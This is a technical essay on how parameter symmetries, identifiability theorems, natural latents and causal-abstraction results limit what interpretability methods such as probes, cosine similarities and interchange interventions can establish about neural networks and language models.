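Attention heads let a language model move information between tokens, the pieces of text it processes. A head computes a query xW_Q for one token and a key yW_K for another, where x and y are the tokens' activation vectors, written as rows. The dot product of query and key, xW_Q W_Kᵀyᵀ, is the attention score, which controls how much information moves. The score depends on the two matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so it stays the same if we replace W_Q by W_Q M and W_K by W_K M⁻ᵀ (the inverse transpose), for any invertible matrix M. In a head with 128 dimensions, M has 16,384 freely adjustable entries. The matrices that produce a head's values and output have the same freedom.

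*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that, for generic weights, these changes and the reordering of heads are the only freedom an attention layer has. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that when a group of query heads shares keys and values, the whole group must also share one M.

Many current models use rotary position encoding, which removes most of this freedom. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score becomes xW_Q R W_Kᵀyᵀ, where R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. M now cancels only if it commutes with R. Tran and colleagues prove that this leaves one rotation and one scale factor per pair, or 128 numbers instead of 16,384. The architecture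 therefore fixes the planes that the pairs span, but not the axes within each plane.

The remaining freedom can still change cosine similarities. Consider a head with two planes and the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0.5. Multiplying the keys' components in the second plane by three and dividing the queries' components there by three leaves every score unchanged. But the keys become (1, 0, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 3), and their cosine similarity falls to 0.1.

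Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity. Two equivalent sets of weights could lead KeyDiff to discard different tokens, though Yao and colleagues don't dispute that the method works. They propose measuring the distance between two keys by how much the attention score would change if one replaced the other, averaged over the queries the model produces. This distance is invariant, and its metric comes from the model's computation rather than from the stored coordinates.

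The stored geometry is still a fact about one trained model, which anyone can check from its weight file. But Yao and colleagues point out that generalising from it requires showing that it recurs in other training runs.

### The residual stream

In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, each block reads from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its result back. Most current language models normalise the vector before each block with RMSNorm, which divides it by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Rotating the vector doesn't change the divisor, which depends only on the vector's length. The gains can differ between coordinates, but engineers can fold them into the next weights. *QuaRot* (2024) explains that one can then rotate the whole stream without changing the outputs, by adjusting every matrix that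 reads from it or writes to it. Later experiments do this to real language models.

The older LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). *KroQuant* (2026) tests this with a random rotation in 64 dimensions. Rotating, normalising and rotating back changes the result by at most 0.0000017 with RMSNorm, but by up to 0.92 with LayerNorm. Older models can still be rotated if one first moves the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) adds that the same method can embed the stream in a wider one, so even the number of coordinates is partly a choice.

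The architecture also leaves the lengths of vectors in the residual stream free. If we double everything the model writes to the stream, RMSNorm divides the factor out, except for a small effect from the tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. Neither rotating nor rescaling the stream changes the cosines between its vectors. The freedom to rotate doesn't extend to the hidden layer inside each feed-forward block, where a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that the weights can't fully absorb a rotation there.

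| Place in the network | Changes that always preserve the output | What the architecture privileges |
|---|---|---|
| Between two linear layers | Any invertible matrix | Nothing |
| ReLU units | Reordering, positive rescaling | Single axes |
| Queries and keys, no rotary encoding | Any invertible matrix | Nothing |
| Queries and keys, rotary encoding | A rotation and a scale factor in each plane | Planes |
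| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains folded in | Rotations and reflections, one overall scale | Angles |

### Adding and copying units

All but one of the changes so far keep layer width fixed. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, let it vary in networks with one hidden layer. They show that a broad class of known symmetries affects the activations only by adding, duplicating or scaling features, or by undoing these operations. They don't claim that the class contains every function-preserving change.

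A network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The inputs 1 and −1 then produce the activation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding a third unit that always outputs 10 and has an outgoing weight of zero leaves the function unchanged, but the vectors become (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), and their cosine similarity rises to 0.99. Theiss and colleagues call the contribution of such units "auxiliary" and the contribution of units the function needs "essential". Duplicating or rescaling units of either kind changes their share of the total.

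Neuroscientists often compare a network with a brain by listing, for each, how similar its responses to each pair of inputs are, and correlating the two lists. Theiss and colleagues prove that in wide enough ReLU networks, the highest and lowest correlations reachable by rewriting the network without changing its function don't depend on what that function is. If the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs to compare, as is common with images, the correlation with any reference list can typically be made as close as one likes to 1 or −1. For 100 images, 4,949 units beyond the minimum are enough. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence about what a wide network computes, unless something restricts which version of the network training produces.

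One such restriction is to choose the version with the smallest sum of squared weights. Under certain conditions, this removes the auxiliary units and gives a unique set of similarities, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the function. In the network c·ReLU(ax) with ac = 6, the smallest value of a² + c² is 12, at a = c ≈ 2.45, whereas the weights 2 and 3 give 13. Weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights, favours smaller sums during training but doesn't guarantee that a network reaches the smallest one.

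The answer also depends on the rule. Theiss and colleagues consider another rule, which minimises the squared activations plus the squared outgoing weights. If the dataset contains the inputs 1 and 2, this rule gives a = 1.64 instead of 2.45. Choosing a rule fixes the activations, but showing that it is the right rule takes an argument about training or about what a brain has to conserve.

### Why linear readings work

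Simple linear probes work well on language models even though so many coordinates are free. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, attribute this to architecture. Attention heads read their values from the residual stream through linear maps, and the final step that scores possible next tokens also reads the stream through a linear map. Saurez and colleagues prove that any feature that passes through such a map must occupy the same subspace in every context.

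The theorem's definition of a feature already requires that a linear map can recover it, so the theorem doesn't show that the features a model uses must be linearly recoverable. Saurez and colleagues allow that features which act through queries and keys may not be.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 but replaced the linear final step with a nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded in those runs. So a model can solve this task without making the answer linearly readable, though one small task can't show how much of the success of probes on large language models is due to linear final steps.

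The proof also needs a metric, because a linear readout fixes which differences between activation vectors matter, but the "relevant component" of a vector is unique only once we define perpendicularity. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning readouts into directions is consistent under every invertible change of coordinates. This causes little trouble in a residual stream with RMSNorm, because the normalisation uses lengths and the permitted changes preserve angles. In query and key space, a probe that can read a feature can still do so after any permitted change, but the feature may no longer point in the probe's direction.

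## Theorems on when data fix the latent variables

The theorems so far describe the ways to rewrite a single network. Identifiability theorems cover more alternatives, namely every model in some family that fits the same data equally well, including models trained separately. If all of these models share a latent variable, up to a stated class of changes, then the data and the family's assumptions together identify it. The results depend heavily on the assumptions, and someone interpreting a deployed model can check only some of them.

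### Two Gaussians and a rotation

Suppose a model draws two latents, z₁ and z₂, independently from a standard Gaussian (mean zero, variance one), and a decoder turns them into a picture of a ball. The first latent sets the ball's height and the second its brightness. Now rotate the latents by 45 degrees:

z₁′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Each new latent has mean zero and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which implies independence because they are jointly Gaussian. The new latents are therefore two independent standard Gaussians, like the old ones. A decoder that undoes the rotation and then applies the old decoder produces exactly the same distribution of pictures. But a picture with latents (1, 1) in the old model has latents (0, 1.41) in the new one, and raising z₁′ alone makes the ball higher and dimmer.

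Collecting more pictures doesn't help identify the latent variables. For linear decoders with Gaussian latents, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains this by counting. Apart from its mean, a Gaussian distribution is determined by its variances and covariances. Ten observed variables have 55 of these, but a matrix that mixes ten latents has 100 entries. The data therefore leave 45 degrees of freedom in the matrix, which correspond to the independent ways to rotate a ten-dimensional space.

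With a linear decoder, the data can fix the latents if we assume that the latents are independent and not Gaussian. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, their joint distribution fills a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees stands it on a corner and makes the two coordinates dependent, because when one is at its maximum the other must be zero. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this dependence to recover the latents up to their order, sign and scale. Engineers use ICA to separate mixed signals recorded by several sensors.

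### Nonlinear decoders

Requiring the latents to be independent does not determine them if the decoder can be any smooth invertible function. Georges Darmois published the basic construction in 1952. Given people's heights and weights, one can keep the height and replace each person's weight by its percentile among people of the same height. Tall people are as likely as short people to be in the top tenth for their height, so this percentile is independent of height, and the height and percentile together still determine the weight. But one could also keep the weight and replace the height by its percentile among people of the same weight. Both descriptions have independent latents and reproduce the data perfectly.

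In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed that if nothing restricts the decoder, there are always infinitely many ways to extract independent latents from the data. Their method, restated in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019), adds one variable at a time and turns each into its percentile given the earlier ones. If the data are height and weight, for example, the starting variable can be any smooth mixture of the two, however meaningless. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that, by independence alone, any observed variable could count as one of the hidden components. The independence of a model's latents is therefore very weak evidence that they match anything in the world.

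The same problem affects work on "disentangled" representations, in which each latent is supposed to follow one factor of variation, such as an object's colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that infinitely many invertible functions preserve the latents' distribution while making every new latent depend on every old one. The result holds for any two or more independent latents with a probability density. A method that uses only the data can't distinguish the old latents from the new ones, and a representation that perfectly disentangles one set entangles the other.

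This can happen with the uniform latents that worked for linear ICA. If two independent latents are uniform between 0 and 1, we can convert each to a standard Gaussian value with the same percentile, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. The point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0), then (0.91, 0.91), and finally (0.82, 0.82). The new latents are also independent and uniform, but both differ from the originals.

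Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility of disentanglement in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. The theorem shows only that the method has to assume some such structure. To test whether existing methods did so successfully, they trained over 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets with 50 random seeds per setting. The seed and the strength of the penalty seemed to matter more than the method. Some runs disentangled the known factors well, but the researchers found no way to identify those runs without labels for the factors. This is a serious problem for interpreting a deployed model, because anyone who had the labels would hardly need the method.

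### Labels and time

Extra information about each data point can rule out the rotation. Suppose the ball pictures come in labelled batches, and the latents are independent within each batch. In batch A both latents have variance 1, and in batch B the first has variance 4 while the second still has variance 1. After the 45-degree rotation, the covariance in batch B is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so the rotated latents violate the assumption of independence within each batch.

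Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, turn this into a general theorem. Their "auxiliary variable" u can be a class label, a time index or almost anything else that someone records alongside the data. Besides some technical conditions, the theorem has three main assumptions:

- Given u, the latents are independent, and each follows a distribution from an exponential family (a broad class that includes the Gaussians) whose k parameters can vary with u.
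- The decoder never gives two different latent settings the same output, before noise.
- With n latents, at least nk + 1 values of u change the parameters in sufficiently different ways. Ten latents with varying means and variances need 21.

In most cases, all models that fit perfectly then have the same latents up to a permutation and a separate function of each one.

The proof in the simplest case, which Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch, compares the probability density of the same data point in different batches. The logarithm of the density is a sum of one contribution from each latent and a term for how much the decoder stretches space. The stretching term is the same in every batch, so subtracting the log density in batch 0 from that in batch τ removes it and leaves Σᵢ (λ_τ,ᵢ − λ₀,ᵢ) qᵢ(zᵢ). Here the λs are known constants for a given model, and qᵢ depends on the type of distribution.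 For Gaussians that differ only in variance, qᵢ is the square of the latent. Any other model that fits perfectly must give the same sums, and with enough batches one can solve for its q values as linear mixtures of the original ones. Independence then rules out the mixing. In this Gaussian case, we recover only the squares of the latents and lose their signs.

There is an exception when the latents are Gaussian and only their means differ between batches, because the data then don't rule out the rotation. Moving the means from (0, 0) to (3, 0) moves the rotated means from (0, 0) to (2.12, 2.12), and the rotated latents are still independent with variance 1. So even with many labels and clearly different classes, the data may identify the latents only up to a linear mixture.

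In simulations with five latents and 40 batches, Khemakhem and colleagues' method recovered latents whose average correlation with the true ones was above 0.95. An ordinary variational autoencoder (a generative model with a fixed prior on its latents) and two variants failed. The paper also claimed that the theorem held for discrete data, but the team withdrew this claim in a corrigendum after finding an error in the proof. Text is discrete, so the theorem does not support claims about language models, although the paper's experiments suggest that some version for discrete data may hold.

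Dependence over time can be used in place of labels to identify the latents. If two latents are independent of each other at every time lag but each depends on its own past, a candidate pair must satisfy many more independence conditions than in a shuffled dataset. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe proofs that, with strong enough time dependence, this identifies the latents up to order and a monotonic function of each. Restricting the decoder is another option, but it is easy to restrict it too much. For example, a decoder whose Jacobian is orthogonal everywhere must be linear apart from a constant shift.

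An analyst can count the labels, and sometimes knows enough about the data to see that the decoder assumption fails. For example, if the ball can roll behind a box, many positions give the same picture. But nobody can directly check that the true latents are independent within each batch, because they are unobserved. The best available test is to fit a model with independent latents to many more batches than the theorem needs. The model may fail to fit, which would count against the assumption.

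### Interventions on hidden causes

Independence can also be the wrong requirement. In the earlier example, X causes Y = X + D, where D is independent noise. A method that requires independent latents will select X and D over X and Y, even if Y is the variable that people can control.

In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) recover hidden causal variables using datasets from several environments, each with an intervention on one variable. They prove that two distinct perfect interventions on each variable are enough, so twenty such datasets are enough for ten variables. A perfect intervention removes all influence from the variable's usual causes. The data still do not determine the order of the variables, where the causal graph permits reordering, or the scale of each variable, which can be changed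 separately by any invertible function. All solutions agree on how strongly the variables influence each other.

The learner doesn't have to know which variable each intervention targeted, but the theorem assumes that the learner knows the number of variables and that the same smooth invertible function produces the observations in every environment. It also assumes "faithfulness", meaning that the variables have no statistical independences beyond those the causal graph implies. With only two variables, one ordinary dataset and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough, barring finely tuned coincidences.

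The freedom shrinks step by step as such datasets arrive. Let X and D be standard Gaussians, and compare four descriptions of the same system, assuming that each new dataset results from an intervention on a single variable:

| Data so far | X and D, independent | X and D, rotated by 45° | D causes Y | X causes Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary dataset | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Plus one where D has variance 4 | Fits | Fails | Fits | Fits |
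| Plus one where someone sets Y at random, ignoring X | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fits |

The second dataset rules out the rotation for the same reason as in the ball example. It can't rule out the third or fourth description, because changing the noise is an imperfect intervention that doesn't remove X's influence on Y. In the third dataset, D equals Y − X, so it varies with both X and Y. That contradicts the first description, in which X and D stay independent, and the third, in which setting Y doesn't change D.

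In general, a change is permitted if it preserves the answer to every query in some set, so adding a query never permits new changes. But the form of the answers matters as much as their content. Someone who insists on X and D can still predict the third dataset perfectly by describing it as an intervention that makes D depend on X. The theorem excludes this description only because it requires each intervention to target one variable. It therefore finds the variables that the available interventions change one at a time. That is a good reason to prefer those variables if one wants to use those interventions, but perhaps not otherwise.

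*Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues, 2026) gives a physical example in which the experiments reveal the hidden variables without changing them. An object has mass m and charge q. One experiment measures the gravitational force on it, which depends only on m, and another measures the force on it in an electric field, which depends only on q. If the data include the gravity experiment alone and both experiments together, a model can use the latents m and m + q. Adding the electric experiment alone rules this out, because its result is a single number that depends on q, and the model would need both latents to compute it. This again depends on a rule about form, that each experiment must use no more latents than its results require. Without that rule, the model could compute q by subtracting m from m + q. Even with the rule,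 the model may use m² and 2q instead of m and q.

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, points out that models with different internal mechanisms can give the same results under every intervention on observed variables. The theorem requires interventions on the process that produced the training data, so overwriting a trained model's activations doesn't satisfy it. A robotics laboratory can intervene on that process by moving one object at a time. For a model trained on internet text, there is usually no record of anyone having changed exactly one hidden cause, and no agreed number of hidden causes.

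A concept may also take up several coordinates. Some theorems then identify only the block of coordinates as a whole, but Zaghw and colleagues prove that interventions on complete blocks keep their causal meaning.

### The last layer of a language model

A theorem for language models has much weaker assumptions but applies only to the last layer. A typical model turns the text so far, x, into a vector f(x) and has a vector g(y) for each possible next token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Cain's rule shows that we can apply any invertible matrix to f without changing these probabilities if we adjust g to match. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove the converse. If two models of this form give the same probabilities for every text, their last-layer vectors differ only by an invertible linear map, even if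 the rest of the two networks are completely different.

The proof starts with the logarithm of the ratio of two tokens' probabilities. For any tokens A and B, this log-ratio is f(x)·(g(A) − g(B)), because the normalising constant cancels. If f(x) has M dimensions, choose M pairs of tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent. The M log-ratios then determine f(x). A second model with the same probabilities has the same log-ratios, so its vector f′(x) must be a linear function of f(x), with the same matrix for every text. The last layer therefore contains the model's log-probabilities in different coordinates. The argument doesn't extend to earlier layers, because the output probabilities don't determine them in this way.

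Linear probes therefore carry over from one model's last layer to the other's, but cosine similarities may not.

The main assumption, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition, is that suitable token pairs exist. Anyone with the weight file can check this by computing the rank of a matrix of differences between token vectors. OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, so it offers plenty of pairs. This is probably the easiest of the theorems' assumptions to verify on a real model.

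The other condition, identical probabilities, is also easy to check, but two separately trained models will almost certainly fail it. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that models with nearly identical probabilities needn't have nearly equivalent vectors, at least if we measure closeness by the usual Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the difference in log-probabilities and is zero only for identical distributions.

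The vectors depend on log-ratios, including those of very unlikely tokens, which barely affect the KL divergence. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion. This changes the log-ratio by about 6.9 but adds less than 0.00001 to the divergence. Nielsen and colleagues build two models whose classes form clusters in different arrangements. They then lengthen the class vectors g(y), which makes both models more confident. As the length goes from 3 to 18, the divergence falls from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the two sets of f vectors, after the best linear matching, stays at or below 0.001.

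Those models are artificial, so Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional last layers. In one run the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another it lay between "automobile" and "horse". The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their correlation after linear matching was only 0.55. The experiment shows that equally accurate models can have different geometry. However, the divergence between the two runs was about 1.1, which is not small, so the experiment doesn't show that this happens in trained models with nearly identical outputs.

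They also propose a stricter distance, based on how much the differences in log-probability vary across inputs and labels. If this distance is ε, the dissimilarity of the vectors, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. For M = 768, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00065, and the image classifiers were too far apart for it to apply. In small synthetic tests, wider networks had both closer outputs and more similar vectors, so the worst case may be uncommon.

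### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell take a different approach. They ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of another agent's, without knowing which latents the other agent uses. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two distant regions of a gas. Alice's latent Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

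- Mediation: given Λ, the observations X₁ and X₂ are independent. Everything that one region reveals about the other goes through Λ.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. One can estimate it accurately from either region, and once it is known, the details of one region provide almost no further information about the other.

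If Alice's latent Λ is natural, it is a function of any latent M of Bob's that satisfies mediation. The idea behind the proof is that X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ, and all the information they share goes through M, so M must determine Λ too. If M is also natural, Λ and M are functions of each other.

Conversely, only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could choose M = X₁, which satisfies mediation trivially because X₁ has no uncertainty once we know it. He could also choose X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of whatever Bob chooses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

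Real latents will meet the conditions only approximately. For a discrete Λ, a short calculation gives

H(Λ | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(Λ | X₁) + H(Λ | X₂)

H(Λ | M) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after learning M, and I(X₁; X₂ | M) is the information that the observations still share given M. So the errors in mediation and redundancy add up. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Let X₁ and X₂ be two batches of 1,000 flips, let M be the bias, and let Λ be the majority result in the first batch. The flips are independent given the bias and the first batch determines Λ, so the first two terms are zero. The second batch leaves about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about Λ, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about Λ, compared with 1 bit before.

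This bound allows for errors in the two conditions, but still assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the observations and about how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. A different division can give a different natural latent or none. Two noisy thermometers with Gaussian errors have no exact natural latent, because no quantity except a constant can be worked out exactly from each reading separately. Averaging many readings from each thermometer gives an approximate natural latent.

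For a deployed model, redundancy is the easier condition to test. An analyst can train one predictor to guess the latent from the first half of a document and another to guess it from the second half. If both do well on new documents, their error rates put upper limits on the two redundancy terms. Mediation is harder to test, because failing to find a remaining dependence between the halves doesn't prove there is none. If Bob is a person, nobody can inspect his latents to check that they satisfy mediation.

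Even a perfect natural latent has no preferred coordinates. The phrase "a function of" allows any function, so if the natural latent consists of a temperature and a pressure, Alice can store the two separately while Bob stores two nonlinear mixtures of them. The theorem guarantees that both versions distinguish the same situations, but translating between them may be hard, and a linear probe that works on Alice's may fail on Bob's.

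## Theorems on causal claims when the variables can be re-chosen

The interventions in the identifiability theorems act on the process that produced the training data. An experimenter can also intervene on a trained network's internal variables by overwriting activations and observing the output. The experimenter first has to decide which variables count as the network's separate parts, and recent theorems show how much the resulting causal claims depend on that decision.

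### Causal models and abstractions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule, called its mechanism, that computes its value from those of other variables. A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses an example from psychology. A child or a chimpanzee sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are of the same kind, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. A small circuit can do this with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ equals A₂ and 0 otherwise, B₂ is defined the same way for A₃ and A₄, and the output C is 1 if B₁ equals B₂ and 0 otherwise. With inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, we get B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0. A hard intervention that sets B₂ to 1 removes B₂'s dependence on A₃ and A₄, and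 C becomes 1.

A neural network can implement this circuit even if none of its units equals B₁. Suppose two hidden units compute ReLU(A₁ − A₂) and ReLU(A₂ − A₁). Both are 0 if the inputs match, and exactly one is 1 if they differ. B₁ is then 1 if the two units are equal and 0 if they aren't. To set B₁ to 0, we can overwrite the units with either (1, 0) or (0, 1).

A circuit is a constructive abstraction of a network if two conditions hold. First, we can give every circuit variable its own group of network variables, with no overlaps, and compute the circuit variable's value from that group alone. Second, overwriting complete groups has the same effect as the matching interventions on the circuit. Some network variables may belong to no group.

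Trained networks rarely divide up this neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work found no suitable groups of units in a network trained on the matching task until it rotated a layer's activation space. Researchers therefore often re-describe the network before they look for groups. A translation is an invertible function from the old variables to new ones, with the mechanisms and interventions rewritten to match. Geiger and colleagues call the circuit an abstraction-under-translation if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network, and they propose this as the definition of what it means for the network to implement a computation.

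The definition is incomplete until it specifies which translations are allowed, for example only rotations or all invertible functions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) unifies several rival definitions in one mathematical scheme, but reports no consensus on which definition suits which situation.

### What happens to "set this variable to zero"

Zaghw and colleagues show with two bits how a translation can change an intervention. XOR is an operation that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Replace (x₁, x₂) by y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂. Nothing is lost, because x₁ = y₁ XOR y₂. Now set x₁ to 0:

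| Old variables before | New variables before | Old variables after | New variables after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

After the intervention, y₁ always equals y₂. In the new variables, setting x₁ to 0 therefore means copying y₂ into y₁ rather than fixing y₁ at a constant.

This copying produces exactly the results that the old description predicts. However, we can no longer compute x₁ and x₂ from separate groups of the new variables, because x₁ requires both y₁ and y₂, and x₂ also requires y₂. The claim that x₁ and x₂ are separate parts of the system therefore goes beyond the predictions, and a change of variables can make it false while leaving every prediction unchanged.

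Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit in which this matters more. It also solves the matching task, but in one step. D₁ is 1 if A₁ equals A₂. D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs, and C copies D₂. Nothing in the circuit uses D₁. If we define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 if D₁ equals D₂ and 0 otherwise, this invertible change turns the one-step circuit into the original two-step circuit, including its mechanisms.

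Setting B₁ to 0 in the two-step circuit makes C equal to 1 exactly when A₃ and A₄ differ. To get the same effect in the one-step circuit, we have to set D₁ to 0 and also replace the rule for D₂ with "1 if A₃ and A₄ differ". All of the effect on the output comes from the new rule for D₂. If every translation is allowed, the one-step circuit implements the two-step algorithm, and the idle variable D₁ is treated as a cause.

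### Changes that keep blocks separate

Suppose a network's variables fall into known blocks, each high-level concept depends on one block, and experimenters overwrite only complete blocks. Zaghw and colleagues prove that a change of variables is guaranteed to keep such an abstraction constructive if and only if it applies an invertible function within each block and then reorders the coordinates. The functions may be nonlinear, but one must keep track of which coordinates belong to which concept.

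The guarantee covers every abstraction that can be built on those blocks. The proof identifies one that breaks under any change outside the class. In that abstraction, each concept is the complete value of its block, so it discards no information and any mixing between blocks is visible.

A coarser abstraction may discard what the change of variables mixed in. Take four bits in two blocks, (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄), with the concepts x₁ XOR x₂ and x₃ XOR x₄. Replace x₁ with y₁ = x₁ XOR x₃ and x₂ with y₂ = x₂ XOR x₃, and leave the other two bits unchanged. This mixes the blocks, but y₁ XOR y₂ still equals x₁ XOR x₂ because x₃ enters twice and cancels.

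In this example, one can still compute each concept from its own block, but a hard intervention on the x variables does not always become a hard intervention on the y variables. "Set (x₁, x₂) to (0, 1)" becomes "copy y₃ into y₁ and its opposite into y₂". However, setting (y₁, y₂) to (0, 1) is a hard intervention that gives the first concept the same value, and it has no side effects if neither block influences the other. An analyst who already knows the concepts may therefore be able to use more changes of variables than the theorem guarantees.

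The theorem does not determine which value to write into a block. Suppose a block holds (u, v), the concept is u + v, and we want to raise it from 0 to 2, starting from (0, 0). The closest point that does this is (1, 1). If we store 3v instead of v, the closest point corresponds to u = 1.8 and v = 0.2. Both edits set the concept to 2, but they may have different effects on anything else that depends on the block. Changing coordinates within a block preserves the concept but can change which edit is smallest, so defining the smallest edit again requires a metric.

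Zaghw and colleagues tested this on autoencoders trained on synthetic data. They trained a reference model and ten others, and kept the four of the ten that reconstructed the data well. They used a closest-point rule to choose an edit in the reference model, carried it over to those four with fitted maps between blocks, and compared the decoded results with the correct ones. The errors were at most 1.2% of the data's variance, compared with about 0.8% for reconstruction without an edit. They used labelled examples to find the concepts, and the architecture matched the way they had generated the data, so the experiment doesn't show how to find blocks in an ordinary network.

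### Any algorithm for the task

If there are no limits on translation, almost nothing is left of the claim that a network uses one algorithm and not another. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for that task, under five assumptions:

- There are countably many possible inputs. This holds for text, and for images with a fixed range of pixel values.
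- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability one for transformers with random real-valued weights.
- At every layer, each possible output is the network's clear first choice for at least one setting of the activations.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with a spare unit in each layer.
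- The network gives the correct output for every input.

The theorem concerns interchange interventions, which replace some activations with their values on another input. An alignment map converts the activations to new coordinates, and the experimenter replaces those assigned to one of the algorithm's variables with their values on the other input. The inverse map then converts the result back into activations, and the network finishes its computation. The algorithm implies what the output should be after each swap.

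The proof constructs an alignment map that works like a lookup table. For example, if the inputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a layer has two units, the map can send the activations for input n to the point (n, n). Each coordinate then identifies the input, so the value of any variable in the algorithm can be read from either one. If the first coordinate stands for the variable "the left pair matches", swapping in its value from input 7 while running input 3 gives the point (7, 3), which no input produces.

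Nothing so far restricts where the inverse map sends (7, 3). If the algorithm outputs "yes" after this swap, we send (7, 3) to an unused setting of the activations that makes the rest of the network answer "yes". An unused setting always exists because there is a continuum of suitable settings but only countably many swaps. The continuum exists because small changes to a setting that gives the network a clear first choice don't change its answer. The full proof repeats this layer by layer and uses the spare units to carry information forward.

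The alignment map therefore encodes the algorithm's output for every swap. The network supplies only a way to produce each output, and its intermediate steps don't matter. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

### What trained alignment maps can do

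To test how far this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps and measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm implies. They used linear maps that could rotate or reflect a layer's activations, and nonlinear maps that were reversible neural networks of various sizes.

They first used the matching task with random vectors as the objects and a small network with three hidden layers. With linear maps, IIA for the two-step algorithm fell substantially in the third layer. With nonlinear maps, it was close to perfect in every layer. So whether the intermediate judgements seem to exist early in the network and then disappear depends on the choice of map.

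The nonlinear maps also reached over 80% IIA on the same network before training, when its weights were random. Guessing would give about 50%.

A third algorithm copies the first object and works out everything else in the last step. IIA for this algorithm stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps. With 1.28 million training examples, it didn't exceed 55% on the training data itself, but with only 1,000 it passed 99%. The activations probably contained the necessary information, since Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with identical activations. But in the third layer, the closest pairs of inputs with the same output were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different outputs. A map for the copying algorithm has to magnify those small differences, and the reversible networks seem to have been too small to do this for a million examples.

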